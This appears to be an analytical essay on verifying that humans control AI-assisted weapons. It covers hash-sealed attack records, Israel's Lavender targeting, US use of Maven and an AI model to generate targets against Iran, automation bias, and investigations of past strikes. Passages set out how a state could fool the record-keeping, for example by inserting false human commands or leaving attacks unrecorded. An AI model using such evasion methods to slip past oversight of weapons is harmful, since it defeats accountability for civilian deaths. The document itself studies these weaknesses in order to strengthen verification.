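The copy on the weapon shows that this console and this weapon were in contact during the engagement. The command's recorded time must also be earlier than the shot's, and clock error affects this comparison as described above.

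In the 2013 version, the treaty body could ask for records only when it had enough evidence to suspect an illegal attack. The state could then reveal selected details. Altmann would also let the body pick attacks at random, after a delay of months but probably not much more than a year. Grounds for suspicion would include a reaction that seemed too fast for a person, or a swarm that split into more groups than the available operators could control.

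Random checks would deter cheating only if there were many of them. Suppose a state carries out 1,000 attacks in a year, 5 of them without a human command. If the treaty body examines 50 attacks, it has a 23 per cent chance of picking at least one of the five. It would have to examine about 450 to raise the chance to 95 per cent, and its staff would still have to recognise that the recording was false.

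Some weapons cannot keep a recording because they destroy themselves in the attack. Altmann proposes that these weapons send their data to the control station immediately before the attack, and that the station compute and store both hashes. This is sensible, but it weakens the scheme in two ways. Both recordings would be in the same place, so a state that can falsify one can probably falsify the other. And if jamming cuts the link, the station would receive nothing about the weapon's final approach.

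In the earlier example of the truck that drives under a bridge after the link fails, the station's recording would end with the operator's choice. Even if the software then picked a different truck, the recording would look like that of an ordinary human-controlled attack. This gap is serious because jamming makes single-use drones among the weapons most likely to need autonomy. Altmann writes that the rules for such weapons still have to be worked out.

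Gubrud and Altmann would exempt some defensive weapons, such as the Phalanx, from the ban when people are too slow to respond, but would still have their use recorded under a responsible commander and operator. By 2024, Altmann listed the inclusion of close-in defences as a matter for further research.

### What a matching hash proves

If the hash of a recording matches the one in the glass box, nobody has changed the recording since the box sealed it. The match is not evidence that the recording was true when it was sealed. For example, a state could let a drone choose its own targets and program the console to insert a suitable false command each time, which the box would seal as it would a real one.

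The camera on the operator's hands makes it harder to fake a human command, because the hands have to move when the commands appear. But a state could tell someone at the console to press a button whenever a lamp came on, and every recording would then show a real person giving a real command. Gubrud and Altmann claim only that the evidence would be hard to forge, not that it would prove who gave a command. A digital signature would not prove this either, since it shows only that someone used the key.

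The seals also do not cover the nomination of the target. If faulty software nominated a warehouse and a person then selected it and gave the command, the attack would still pass the treaty body's test.

A hash can also unintentionally reveal a record that is easy to guess. An outsider cannot work backwards from the hash, but can hash a guess and see whether the result matches. If a record contains only "approved" or "rejected", this takes at most two guesses. If the only unknown is a target number from 1 to 10,000, a laptop can try every possibility in well under a second. To prevent this, the record-keeper can add a long random number to each record before hashing it and keep that number secret with the record until disclosure. A 128-bit number has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, too many to try.

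Long video recordings need less added protection because they contain so much unpredictable detail. Gubrud and Altmann reason that a thief who stole the treaty body's database would find only "strings of gibberish". This is true of the hashes, but each identifier also includes a time. A thief who knew which console each identifier came from could work out how many attacks a unit had carried out and when, which would be useful to an enemy during a war. A state could instead put each day's identifiers in a Merkle tree and give the treaty body only the root, then disclose the number of attacks once it was no longer sensitive.

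### Attacks that leave no record

Hash chains and Merkle trees protect only the records entered into them. A numbered log shows an obvious gap if staff remove an entry, but not if nobody recorded the attack in the first place. Random checks also miss unrecorded attacks, because the treaty body can select only from attacks it knows about. To find a missing record, an investigator needs a count of attacks from a source independent of the log.

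Munitions provide one. The glass box on the weapon provides another if it detects shots with its own sensor, an option in the 2013 paper, and does not rely on a signal from the weapon. Suppose that a drone unit's figures for a month look like this:

| Source | Missiles |
|---|---|
| Depot: issued to the unit | 40 |
| Depot: returned unfired | 28 |
| Glass boxes on the drones: launches | 11 |
| Log: missiles released on a recorded command | 10 |

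The unit used 12 missiles, but the boxes detected only 11 launches. The missing missile may have gone down with a crashed drone, or a drone may have fired it while its box was broken. One of the 11 launches also has no recorded command. The log may have lost that command, or the drone may have fired without one. The figures do not show which explanation is correct in either case, but they give the investigator two specific events to ask about. The comparison is much less reliable if one officer controls both the depot's books and the log.

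Counting munitions is less useful for guns such as the Phalanx, which fires so fast that the number of rounds used indicates little about the number of engagements. Counting munitions also can't show that the record of a rejected nomination is missing. Detecting that omission requires the targeting software to number its nominations as it makes them and send the numbers to someone outside the unit. If the software made 145 nominations and the file contains 135, an investigator can ask what happened to the other ten.

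A state could also avoid creating a record by using a weapon without a glass box. The 2013 scheme would require states to register every remotely operated weapon with the treaty body, but a cheating state would leave some off the list. Altmann suggests collecting witness accounts and searching the internet for signs of violations. If residents film a drone strike at 14:10 and no state has an identifier for that time and place, someone has probably left out a record. The treaty body would still have to find out whose drone it was.

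### Secrecy, cheating and political will

Armed forces will object that outsiders could learn their secrets. Altmann agrees that monitoring attacks as they happen would be too intrusive and could help an enemy. Under the scheme, the state keeps the recordings, the treaty body receives only hashes and times, and disclosure comes when the data no longer affect the fighting. This answers much of the objection, but a one-year delay may be too short, because a recording of what an operator saw also reveals how good the sensors are, and a force may use the same sensors for decades. States would probably insist on showing only parts of each recording. A Merkle tree would let them do so if the console hashed each part separately from the start.

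Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible compared with that of the weapons. Forces already routinely record remotely controlled attacks, so they would need to add only the hashing software, the boxes and a way to read them out. The software is already widely used. The estimate excludes the cost of inspectors, who would have to visit consoles and weapons in many countries, some of them at war.

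Altmann offers less on cheating, writing that researchers still need to study it and possible countermeasures systematically. The scheme could not detect a state that obeyed the treaty for ten years while secretly preparing software to make its drones autonomous on the first day of a major war, because the state's records would be genuine until that day. Gubrud and Altmann recognise this danger, but argue that powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive development and testing, which is difficult to hide. This argument is weaker now than it was in 2013, because forces can openly test automatic target recognition on drones that still have an operator. Gubrud and Altmann also thought that weapons of strategic importance might need stronger measures.

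Altmann notes that the US National Security Commission on AI called arms control for AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable". The scheme partly addresses this problem. It would let inspectors check how a state had used its weapons, but not what those weapons could do.

Altmann thinks the main obstacle is political will, and hopes that states will come to see a ban as in their own "enlightened" interest. History gives limited support for this hope. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examines 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and finds that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, which limited US and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

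Wan and colleagues conclude that verification requires mutual trust at a time when both sides feel very vulnerable. They suggest that willing states go ahead without the major military powers, as 111 states did in signing the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Such a group could test glass boxes on its own weapons. But the United States, Russia and China did not sign that convention, and a treaty without them would leave out many of the attacks that most need checking.

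States could seal records without waiting for a treaty. Altmann proposes that they could start with a trusted intermediary, which would hold the recordings' hashes and confirm on request that a recording was authentic. A single country could do the same by depositing its hashes with a court or its parliament's auditors. This would not reveal a recording that was false from the start, but it would prevent a ministry from altering a genuine one undetected after a strike had become a scandal.

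The scheme's separate parts have long been in use. Surety's hash chain is more than 30 years old, and public certificate logs have operated on the internet for years. But Altmann wrote in April 2024 that the complete scheme still needed development and testing, beginning with computer simulations of the glass boxes and their communications, and that later hardware tests would require states to cooperate. Someone may have built a prototype since then, perhaps in secret, but Altmann's article remains the latest firm evidence of the scheme's progress.

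## Whether a recorded approval shows human judgement

Even a sealed record cannot show whether Colonel Brandt spent 95 seconds thinking about truck T-17 or merely had the file open. Critics of AI-assisted targeting argue that many approvals are equally poor or worse evidence that anyone judged the target, even though an officer with the proper authority gave them.

To exercise judgement, an approver needs enough time to examine the target, information that could expose a mistake, the competence to recognise the mistake, and the freedom to refuse. If any of these is missing, the approval adds little to the software's recommendation. For example, an officer who has an hour but sees only the software's summary can't find an error that the summary doesn't reveal. Even an officer who finds the error can't act on it if ordered to approve.

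Showing human judgement is a stricter test than showing authorisation, which a commander can give without opening the file. Marijan, in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, warns that faster targeting could make judgement "procedural rather than reflective". The advocacy group ARI, in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), claims that short decision windows and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking, reduce on-the-loop supervision to rubber-stamping. Much of the public evidence on whether this happens comes from the wars in Gaza and Iran.

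### Lavender

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the news site Local Call, drew on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war and worked with AI that generated targets. They described a program called Lavender that rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. It had learned the features of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, such as their communication patterns, and looked for the same features in the rest of the population. At its peak it marked about 37,000 people.

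About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of these people by hand and found that Lavender had classified 90 per cent of them correctly. According to the officers, the army then approved sweeping use of the lists and asked staff to treat a mark more or less as an order, without requiring them to look at the raw intelligence. One senior officer, B., spent about 20 seconds on each target and checked only that the person was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. B. claimed to have had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

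The expected harm to civilians still had to be examined separately afterwards. Two of the officers said that in the first weeks the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. A Washington Post investigation, as recounted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, instead reported that the limit rose from one civilian to 15 for each high-level operative.

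The review B. described was too quick, but its more serious failing was that it relied on too little information. Lavender's known mistakes included police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people who had ended up with a militant's old phone. Many of them were men, and checking that the target was male would not have caught those mistakes, however long the officer took. Officers also had little freedom to refuse, since superiors kept demanding more targets and, B. said, "really shouted at us."

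At 20 seconds each, 37,000 reviews take about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts for one officer. The table shows how much time longer reviews would have taken.

| Time per review | Total for 37,000 reviews | Working days for 50 officers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | Half a day |
| 5 minutes | 3,083 hours | 8 |
| 30 minutes | 18,500 hours | 46 |

So the number of names alone did not make 20-second decisions necessary. A large army could have found 50 officers, or 200, for the task if it had been willing to wait. Another intelligence officer defended the practice by saying that for a junior militant "you don't want to invest manpower and time in it". The totals are only illustrative, because 37,000 is the largest number of people Lavender marked, not the number of approvals, and the 20-second figure comes from one officer.

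A 10 per cent error rate would mean 3,700 mistakes among 37,000 people, but the army measured that rate on a sample, presumably at one threshold. B. said that on days without enough targets the army attacked at a lower threshold, and at times Lavender then marked many police officers and civil defence staff. The error rate on those days was probably higher than 10 per cent.

The Israeli military rejects this account. It told The Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives it may attack. It denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures require an individual assessment of the expected military advantage and civilian harm. It also rejected outright the claim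 that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

The two accounts conflict less than they first appear to about review, because a directive sets out what analysts must do, while the officers described what they did. They conflict directly about the software. +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli military AI centre described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," the officer said, adding that people make the final decisions. The lecture described the system's use in 2021, so it does not prove what the army did in 2023, but it is hard to reconcile with such a broad denial. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) also notes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

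RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautions that nobody can fully test +972's reporting unless the military opens its systems. Authorisation records would settle much of the dispute. If analysts examined each target independently, the logs should record the intelligence they opened and at least some rejections of civilian men.

### The pace of strikes on Iran

According to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, cited by Just Security, the US military used Maven in the 2019 operation that killed Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State group. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) wrote in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign against Iran. This was more than double the tempo at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

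The published figures imply the following averages.

| Figure | Average interval between targets |
|---|---|
| 13,000 strikes in 38 days | 4.2 minutes |
| 2,000 targets in 96 hours | 2.9 minutes |
| 1,000 targets in 24 hours | 86 seconds |
| 5,000 targets in one day, a pace that Project Maven says it has since reached | 17 seconds |

The job of approving targets is almost certainly shared. If one person had to approve them all, the last row would leave less time for each target than B. spent in Gaza. Twenty commanders working in shifts around the clock, with ten on duty at any moment, would have about 14 minutes for each of 1,000 targets and just under three minutes for each of 5,000. The missing numbers are how many people had authority to approve strikes, and how many of the targets their staffs had prepared before the war.

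Responsible Statecraft's *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?* overstates its case in arguing that people cannot verify enough targets for 1,000 strikes a day. A thousand one-hour checks would take 125 analysts one eight-hour shift, which the US military could manage, and staff can check a fixed site months in advance. However, early checks become outdated, as the reported warnings about old data before the Minab school strike suggest, and the pace of strikes leaves less time to repeat them.

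Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told a House subcommittee in May that Maven and a related data platform had compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds". Stanley also wrote that the time needed to synchronise targeting in the Middle East had fallen from weeks to hours. The whole targeting cycle can therefore hardly take seconds, and Stanley did not specify which step does. If it is the search for a target, the approver may have lost no time, but if it is the approval, the critics are right.

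Officials have mostly addressed who makes the final decision rather than how carefully they make it. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that people retain the final decision on targets, according to The Independent's *Concerns raised over US military ‘using AI’ in Iran war* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions" and that AI "is not making lethal decisions", as NBC Palm Springs' *Pentagon Struggles with AI Limits as Iran War Intensifies* (2026) reported. Global Security Review argues more fully that targeting remains a command process because analysts verify the intelligence, lawyers review it and commanders decide. All of this can be true whether a commander studied the file for an hour or glanced at it, and B.'s decisions were also human decisions in Hegseth's sense.

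Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that they doubted whether human approval is enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. They warned that operators may not have time to check targeting systems' output, according to Lenta.ru's *Конгрессу США рассказали об опасном аспекте развития ИИ* (2026), a Russian summary of coverage in Defense News. The Defense News coverage concluded that it is becoming hard to establish whether an operator meaningfully distinguished the target before a strike, and that what matters is whether the person deciding has enough time, information and authority.

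The hearing was probably the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. The commission heard from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and three researchers, and included +972's Lavender investigation in the hearing record. The witnesses stated the objection clearly, but none of the five represented the Pentagon, so the hearing is weak evidence of US targeting practice.

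### Experiments on automation bias

Even an approver with plenty of time may simply agree with the machine. The former Pentagon advisers Horowitz and Kahn tested this in a preregistered experiment, with the design and hypotheses fixed in advance, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). A representative sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries performed an identification task in a national security setting. Horowitz and Kahn varied whether the advice came from a person or an AI system, and whether they described that adviser as highly competent or less so.

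People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to distrust the algorithm. Those who knew a little were prone to automation bias, and that bias levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task, a person's general trust in AI and the description of the adviser's competence also affected deference.

A short course could teach an officer just enough to go from trusting the software too little to trusting it too much, so a training certificate in the file is weak evidence of competence. Some officers will also probably check a system less if they hear in a briefing that it is right 90 per cent of the time.

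The participants were members of the public, not targeting officers, and nobody's life depended on their answers. Horowitz and Kahn cite other research finding that people grow more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rise, which would make a commander more careful than a survey respondent. Fatigue and pressure for more targets would have the opposite effect. Patriot crews in 2003 were professionals with lives at stake, but the Army had trained them to trust the system.

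A rough calculation shows how harmful deference can be. In US military tests from 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time and human analysts about 84 per cent, according to Tech Brew. Those figures are old, and today's models are very likely better. The calculation assumes that software labels 100 objects with 60 per cent accuracy, and that an analyst who examines them judges each label correctly 84 per cent of the time.

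| How often the analyst accepts a label without looking | Labels accepted | Wrong labels among them |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 57 | 6 (11%) |
| Half the time | 78 | 23 (30%) |
| Always | 100 | 40 (40%) |

An analyst working without software would get 16 of the 100 wrong. Careful review of the software's labels results in fewer errors, but also rejects about ten correct labels. An analyst who looks only half the time does much worse than one with no software. The calculation also overstates how well the reviewer would catch errors, because it assumes that the analyst and the software make unrelated mistakes. Both may well mistake the same muddy water tanker for a launcher.

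### What happens to the time AI saves

Supporters reply that these tools give approvers more information to base their judgement on. Task & Purpose reported that Joseph Votel, a retired US general, favours AI in target selection because it can go through huge amounts of data much faster than people can. Deptula drew the line "between AI supporting the kill chain and AI controlling the kill chain".

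The best example is Palantir's AI search for signs of civilians near a target. It scans reports and social media posts that, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, are too numerous for staff to use easily by hand within a targeting cycle. The search improves the approver's information, whereas spending more time on an old map would not. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, which campaigns for fewer civilian casualties, agreed that AI could help armed forces do better, but saw a tension between its speed and the need to assess thoroughly who is near the target.

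B. defended the machine more harshly, claiming to trust a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". Exhaustion or a desire for revenge can distort human judgement, but that is an argument for replacing it. An army that accepts this argument should not then present the soldier's approval as the safeguard.

Whether AI leads to more checking depends on how commanders use the time it saves. Suppose a targeting team has 80 working hours a day, and each target takes three hours to find and one hour to check, so the team handles 20 a day. If software cuts the finding to half an hour, the team can stay at 20 targets and check each for three and a half hours, keep the one-hour check and handle 53, or cut the check to ten minutes and handle 120.

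The evidence so far suggests that AI leads to more targets rather than more checking. RUSI concluded that Israel's use of AI in Gaza had been more about speed than accuracy. In testimony, Stanley measured success by targets and time saved, and gave no figure for checking. A US Air Force squadron that tested an AI tool for dynamic targeting in June 2025 wanted both to reduce its staff's mental load and to speed up the process, but a commander can easily use up the reduction in mental load by pushing for more speed.

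Delay can also lead to deaths. Deptula recalled that restrictive rules in Afghanistan led the United States to pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, and asked how many people died as a result. In a war with China, with thousands of targets a day, Deptula would not use the civilian-harm tools against an invasion fleet. That is reasonable for ships at sea, but a Pentagon official warned the magazine that relying on speed puts civilians at much higher risk, and that Chinese jamming could cause weapons to hit them.

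### Measuring a review

Armed forces could collect evidence of real review when each approval is made. The simplest measure is the time between the approver opening a file and making the decision, which software can record. A very short time can show that the approver did not read the whole file, since nobody can read ten pages in 20 seconds. A long time is little evidence of review, because the approver may have been on the telephone. If the system imposes a minimum of 60 seconds, officers can wait it out, so anyone checking the records should look for approvals that cluster at 61 or 62 seconds. A quick approval is not always careless, since a commander who has followed one target all week may need only ten seconds on the day.

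Logs can also show which source material the approver opened. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that a bipartisan House bill of July 2026, the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source. This would address the right weakness, because B. never checked the evidence behind the mark. But people can open a document without reading it, and "non-AI" is hard to define. A drone video is a non-AI source, but software may have picked those 40 seconds out of 500 hours. An analyst who knows that the software has called a truck a launcher will also tend to see launch tubes. Asking the analyst to record a judgement before seeing the software's would be a better test, though it takes longer.

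Refusal rates are easy to compute, but a low rate does not show that a commander approves nominations without judgement. A commander who approves 980 of 1,000 nominations may have received mostly good ones. The two reviewers below have identical refusal rates, and neither ever refuses a correct nomination.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong nominations, out of 1,000 | 22 | 200 |
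| Share of the wrong ones that the reviewer catches | About 90% | 10% |
| Refusals | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong nominations approved | 2 | 180 |

High refusal rates can also mislead. If a force expects its officers to refuse 5 per cent of targets, they will find that many to refuse. Under the check that B. described in Gaza, officers would have refused a target whenever Lavender marked a woman, and an outsider could have taken those refusals as proof of scrutiny.

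Telling the two reviewers apart requires knowing how often each catches a mistake, which can be measured using test cases with known errors. Staff mix false nominations, such as a school given the file of a barracks, in with the ordinary ones and count how many the reviewer rejects. If the reviewer catches a share *d* of errors and refuses a share *r* of all nominations, then the share of nominations that are wrong is roughly *r*/*d*. If the reviewer refuses 2 per cent of nominations, about 2 per cent are wrong when *d* is 0.9, and about 20 per cent when *d* is 0.1. The officers said the army sampled the software's accuracy in Gaza, but a test of this kind would have measured the reviewers' accuracy.

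Testing reviewers with planted errors is the strongest of these measures, but it needs many cases. A reviewer who catches 18 of 20 errors may have a true rate anywhere from about 68 to 99 per cent, while catching 180 of 200 narrows the range to between 85 and 94. The result also depends on which errors are included. Test designers include mistakes they have thought of, such as targeting a school with a playground, which is easier to spot than a family that moved into a warehouse last week. Officers who know that a drill is under way also pay closer attention than they would in the sixth hour of a night shift. Hiding the tests among live nominations would solve this, but the system would have to make it impossible for a false nomination to reach a weapon.

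None of these numbers is a good measure of an officer's freedom to refuse. An officer may catch every planted error in a drill, where refusing has no consequences, and approve doubtful targets during a war because a superior is demanding more. Investigators could look at what followed past refusals, including whether someone sent the same target to a more willing officer. They would also need records of attacks people chose not to make. In 2010, Houston Cantwell, then an F-16 pilot, was escorting an Army convoy in Afghanistan when it came under fire from buildings in a town. Bombing them would have been lawful, but Cantwell and a wingman worried about the people nearby, saw that the fire was doing little damage, and held off. A gunship destroyed the firing positions 15 minutes later, and a log of engagements would contain only that attack.

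## What records have shown in investigations of strikes

Investigators of real strikes usually have much less information than Colonel Brandt's invented log provides. They piece events together from system tapes, radio recordings, chat messages, satellite images, and witnesses who may misremember or have something to hide. In some cases, a recording has overturned the official account within weeks. In others, the correct information was on file before the strike, but nobody used it.

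### The tapes of the USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a radar and weapons system that can track many aircraft at once. Its captain, Will Rogers, gave the order to fire after crew members reported that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards the ship. At the Pentagon's first press conference on the incident, Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave much the same account.

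Aegis had also recorded its data on tape. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the US Navy's formal investigation, and his team found that the tapes and the crew's statements differed on almost every important point. The Pentagon released a censored version of the team's report that August.

| | Crew's reports and first public account | Aegis tapes |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Descending, at about 7,800 feet | Climbing steadily since take-off, at about 12,000 feet |
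| Speed | About 450 knots | About 380 knots |
| Transponder | A military code associated with F-14s | A civilian code only |
| Route | Outside the civilian air corridor | Inside it |

The tapes also helped explain the transponder error. The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. An operator on the Vincennes selected the airliner there and apparently left the transponder reader pointing at the airport as the airliner flew away. The reader then probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground.

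The consoles had the correct altitude figures throughout, so no equipment fault explained the altitude reports. Fogarty suggested that stress had led crew members to unconsciously distort the data to fit the attack they expected, and called this "scenario fulfillment".

Investigators could tell from the tapes what the airliner did and what Aegis detected, but not what Rogers knew. The ship's large displays did not show altitude, so Rogers depended on what others called out. To find out what they had told him, Fogarty had to rely largely on the memories of the same people whose accounts had been discredited by the tapes. Rogers had less than four minutes between hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. To judge the captain's decision rather than the crew's actions as a whole, an investigator needs a recording of what Rogers heard in those minutes.

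The Navy held the tapes and decided what to release to the public. Crowe did not acknowledge until 1992, on television, that the Vincennes had been inside Iranian territorial waters when it fired. The ship's navigation data must have shown this from the start.

### The hospital in Kunduz

On 3 October 2015, a US AC-130 gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF). The attack killed 42 staff and patients and injured dozens more, according to *“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024). MSF had given the US military the hospital's coordinates days earlier.

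US Central Command released a redacted version of its investigation the following April. Using recordings of the crew's conversations and radio traffic, along with dozens of interviews, the investigators reconstructed a chain of failures:

1. The crew took off early to help troops they believed were under attack, without the usual briefing and without the no-strike list loaded on the aircraft.
2. The aircraft's satellite link failed in flight, so the crew could neither send video to headquarters nor receive electronic messages.
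3. The crew thought someone had fired a missile at them and moved to a more distant orbit, where their sensors were less accurate. When they entered the coordinates of the intended target, an Afghan intelligence building that the Taliban had seized, the sensors pointed to an open field.
4. They looked for a nearby building that fitted the verbal description they had received, and settled on the hospital.
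5. Back in the original orbit, the sensors pointed to the correct building, but the crew kept to the one they had chosen.
6. About a minute before firing, the crew radioed the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters at Bagram. Staff there had the no-strike list, which included the hospital, and did not notice the match.

The radio call in the last step matters most for assigning fault. The record of it allowed investigators to establish that a headquarters with a working copy of the list had received the coordinates in time to object. Without that record, the investigation might well have attributed the strike only to a confused crew and a broken antenna.

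Because the link failed, no video reached Bagram, and later work could not establish how a second viewer would have identified the building. The American commander on the ground, who authorised the attack, could not see it either. Even a complete log of that approval could misidentify the target, since the commander meant the intelligence building and the crew were aiming at the hospital.

MSF staff telephoned the US military during the attack, but by the time headquarters understood, the gunship had stopped firing. MSF wanted an independent international commission to investigate, but neither the US nor the Afghan government agreed to one. Outsiders therefore had to work from the redacted report. The military disciplined 16 people and, as Hathaway and Khan recount, concluded that the attack was a "tragic accident" and not a war crime.

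### Strike logs in the US casualty files

The Kunduz investigation was exceptional because the victim was an international charity and the strike drew worldwide press coverage. Hathaway, a law professor at Yale, and Khan, a journalist, studied ordinary cases. They used the US military's confidential assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties. Khan had obtained most of these assessments by suing the Pentagon, and had also visited the sites of more than 100 incidents in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan.

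They list incomplete or inaccurate strike logs among the recurring faults in these assessments, along with inadequate video, ignorance of the area, failure to consider credible new information, and letting units investigate themselves.

An error in the strike log can do more damage than the other faults because an assessor may use the log to decide whether to assess a report at all. Suppose a family reports that a bomb killed three people in a village at dusk. The assessor searches the log for a US strike at that place and time. If a clerk entered the coordinates of the next village, or recorded two bombs as one, the search finds nothing, and the assessor can reject the report without looking at the family's photographs. The report then enters the statistics as a false allegation, which makes the log look more reliable than it is.

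The sample covers only reports that reached the military, so it omits deaths that nobody reported, and the sites Khan visited were not a random selection of all strikes. It is good evidence that bad logs were a recurring problem, but weaker evidence of how often they were decisive.

A strike at Baghuz, Syria, in March 2019 was recorded in a secure chat as well as in the log. Partner forces under attack by the Islamic State group had asked for air support, and the US ground commander authorised the strike after receiving incorrect confirmation that there were no civilians in the area. Afterwards one analyst asked in the chat, "Who dropped that?" Another replied, "We just dropped on 50 women and children."

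The ground unit that had ordered the strike also assessed the casualties. When the strike became public two years later, Central Command said the strike had killed 16 fighters and four civilians. The command said it could not classify 60 other dead as civilians, in part because women and children in the Islamic State group sometimes fought. The chat message shows that someone in the military raised the alarm immediately, which a log with only the time, place and munition would not have shown. The message does not prove who the 60 were, since an analyst watching a screen could easily miscount or misidentify people.

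An Air Force lawyer went further and alleged, in an email that The New York Times described in 2021, that a unit had entered false strikes in its log to cover up such incidents. A later Army review of Baghuz criticised how units reported the strike but did not find deliberate concealment. Hash chains would not have exposed entries that were false from the start. The chat system was the better safeguard because different people wrote in it, for a different purpose, without knowing that anyone would later compare it with the log.

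Hathaway and Khan's third example is the drone strike in Kabul in August 2021. The military meant to hit a member of the Islamic State's Afghan branch driving a car with explosives. The strike instead killed ten civilians, including an aid worker and seven children from the same family, and the Pentagon later called it a "tragic mistake". The military's own investigation showed that analysts had suspected civilian casualties within minutes, but the public learned this only in 2023, when Khan reported it.

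### Maven in Somalia and Syria

None of these investigations had to establish what an AI system had contributed. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) tried to establish this for the first years of Project Maven. Airwars, an organisation that documents civilian harm from military action, published the analysis jointly with The Intercept, which ran it under the headline *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*.

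Shabibi describes an attack in Syria in October 2019, during the US special forces raid on the compound of the Islamic State leader al-Baghdadi. About 300 metres from the compound, two friends were driving an agricultural worker named Barakat home. Maven's software detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack, which killed both friends and blew off Barakat's right arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and has never released the results of a second review.

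Maven's part in the operation became public only in 2026, in Katrina Manson's book. According to the published facts, the software found a vehicle and a person decided it was a threat. Shabibi's description of the strike as an "AI-powered attack" goes further than that. Nobody outside the military knows what the commander saw or heard between the detection and the decision, or whether either review looked at the detection. If the file recorded only that the commander had spotted a vehicle and ordered the strike, a reviewer would have had no reason to ask about software.

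Shabibi compares the two years before Maven arrived in Somalia with the two years after. Manson dates the arrival to December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures, which come from Airwars' records of alleged US strikes.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
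| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths comes from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. About 35 of the 54 additional deaths therefore correspond to the larger number of strikes, and 19 to a higher toll per strike. The share of harmful strikes rose from one in seven (roughly 9 of 64) to one in five (a little over 30 of 153), but chance alone could produce a difference of that size.

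Maven was also one of several changes. Shortly before it arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, but the administration loosened those rules. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the casualties from each.

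Maven probably contributed to the number of strikes, but this is an inference from the fact that one of its purposes was to find more targets faster. The accuracy figures don't show whether it did. Manson reports that the first models correctly detected fewer than 30 per cent of objects in unfamiliar terrain, and at times fewer than 10 per cent, but does not tie those figures to Somalia, where drone footage had supplied the models' first training data. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data from 2024 still put Maven's accuracy below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility.

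Shabibi concludes, more cautiously than the headline, that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology is critical to protecting civilians. The disagreement can't be resolved from the available numbers, because the number of strikes that Maven assisted remains classified.

Researchers could make a much better comparison if they knew which of the 153 later strikes had used a Maven detection. They could then compare those strikes with the others from the same months, under the same rules of engagement, though they would still have to allow for the possibility that units used the software mainly for harder targets. The military may already record which strikes used a detection, or hold data from which analysts could reconstruct it. Outsiders cannot tell whether the information is missing or only secret.

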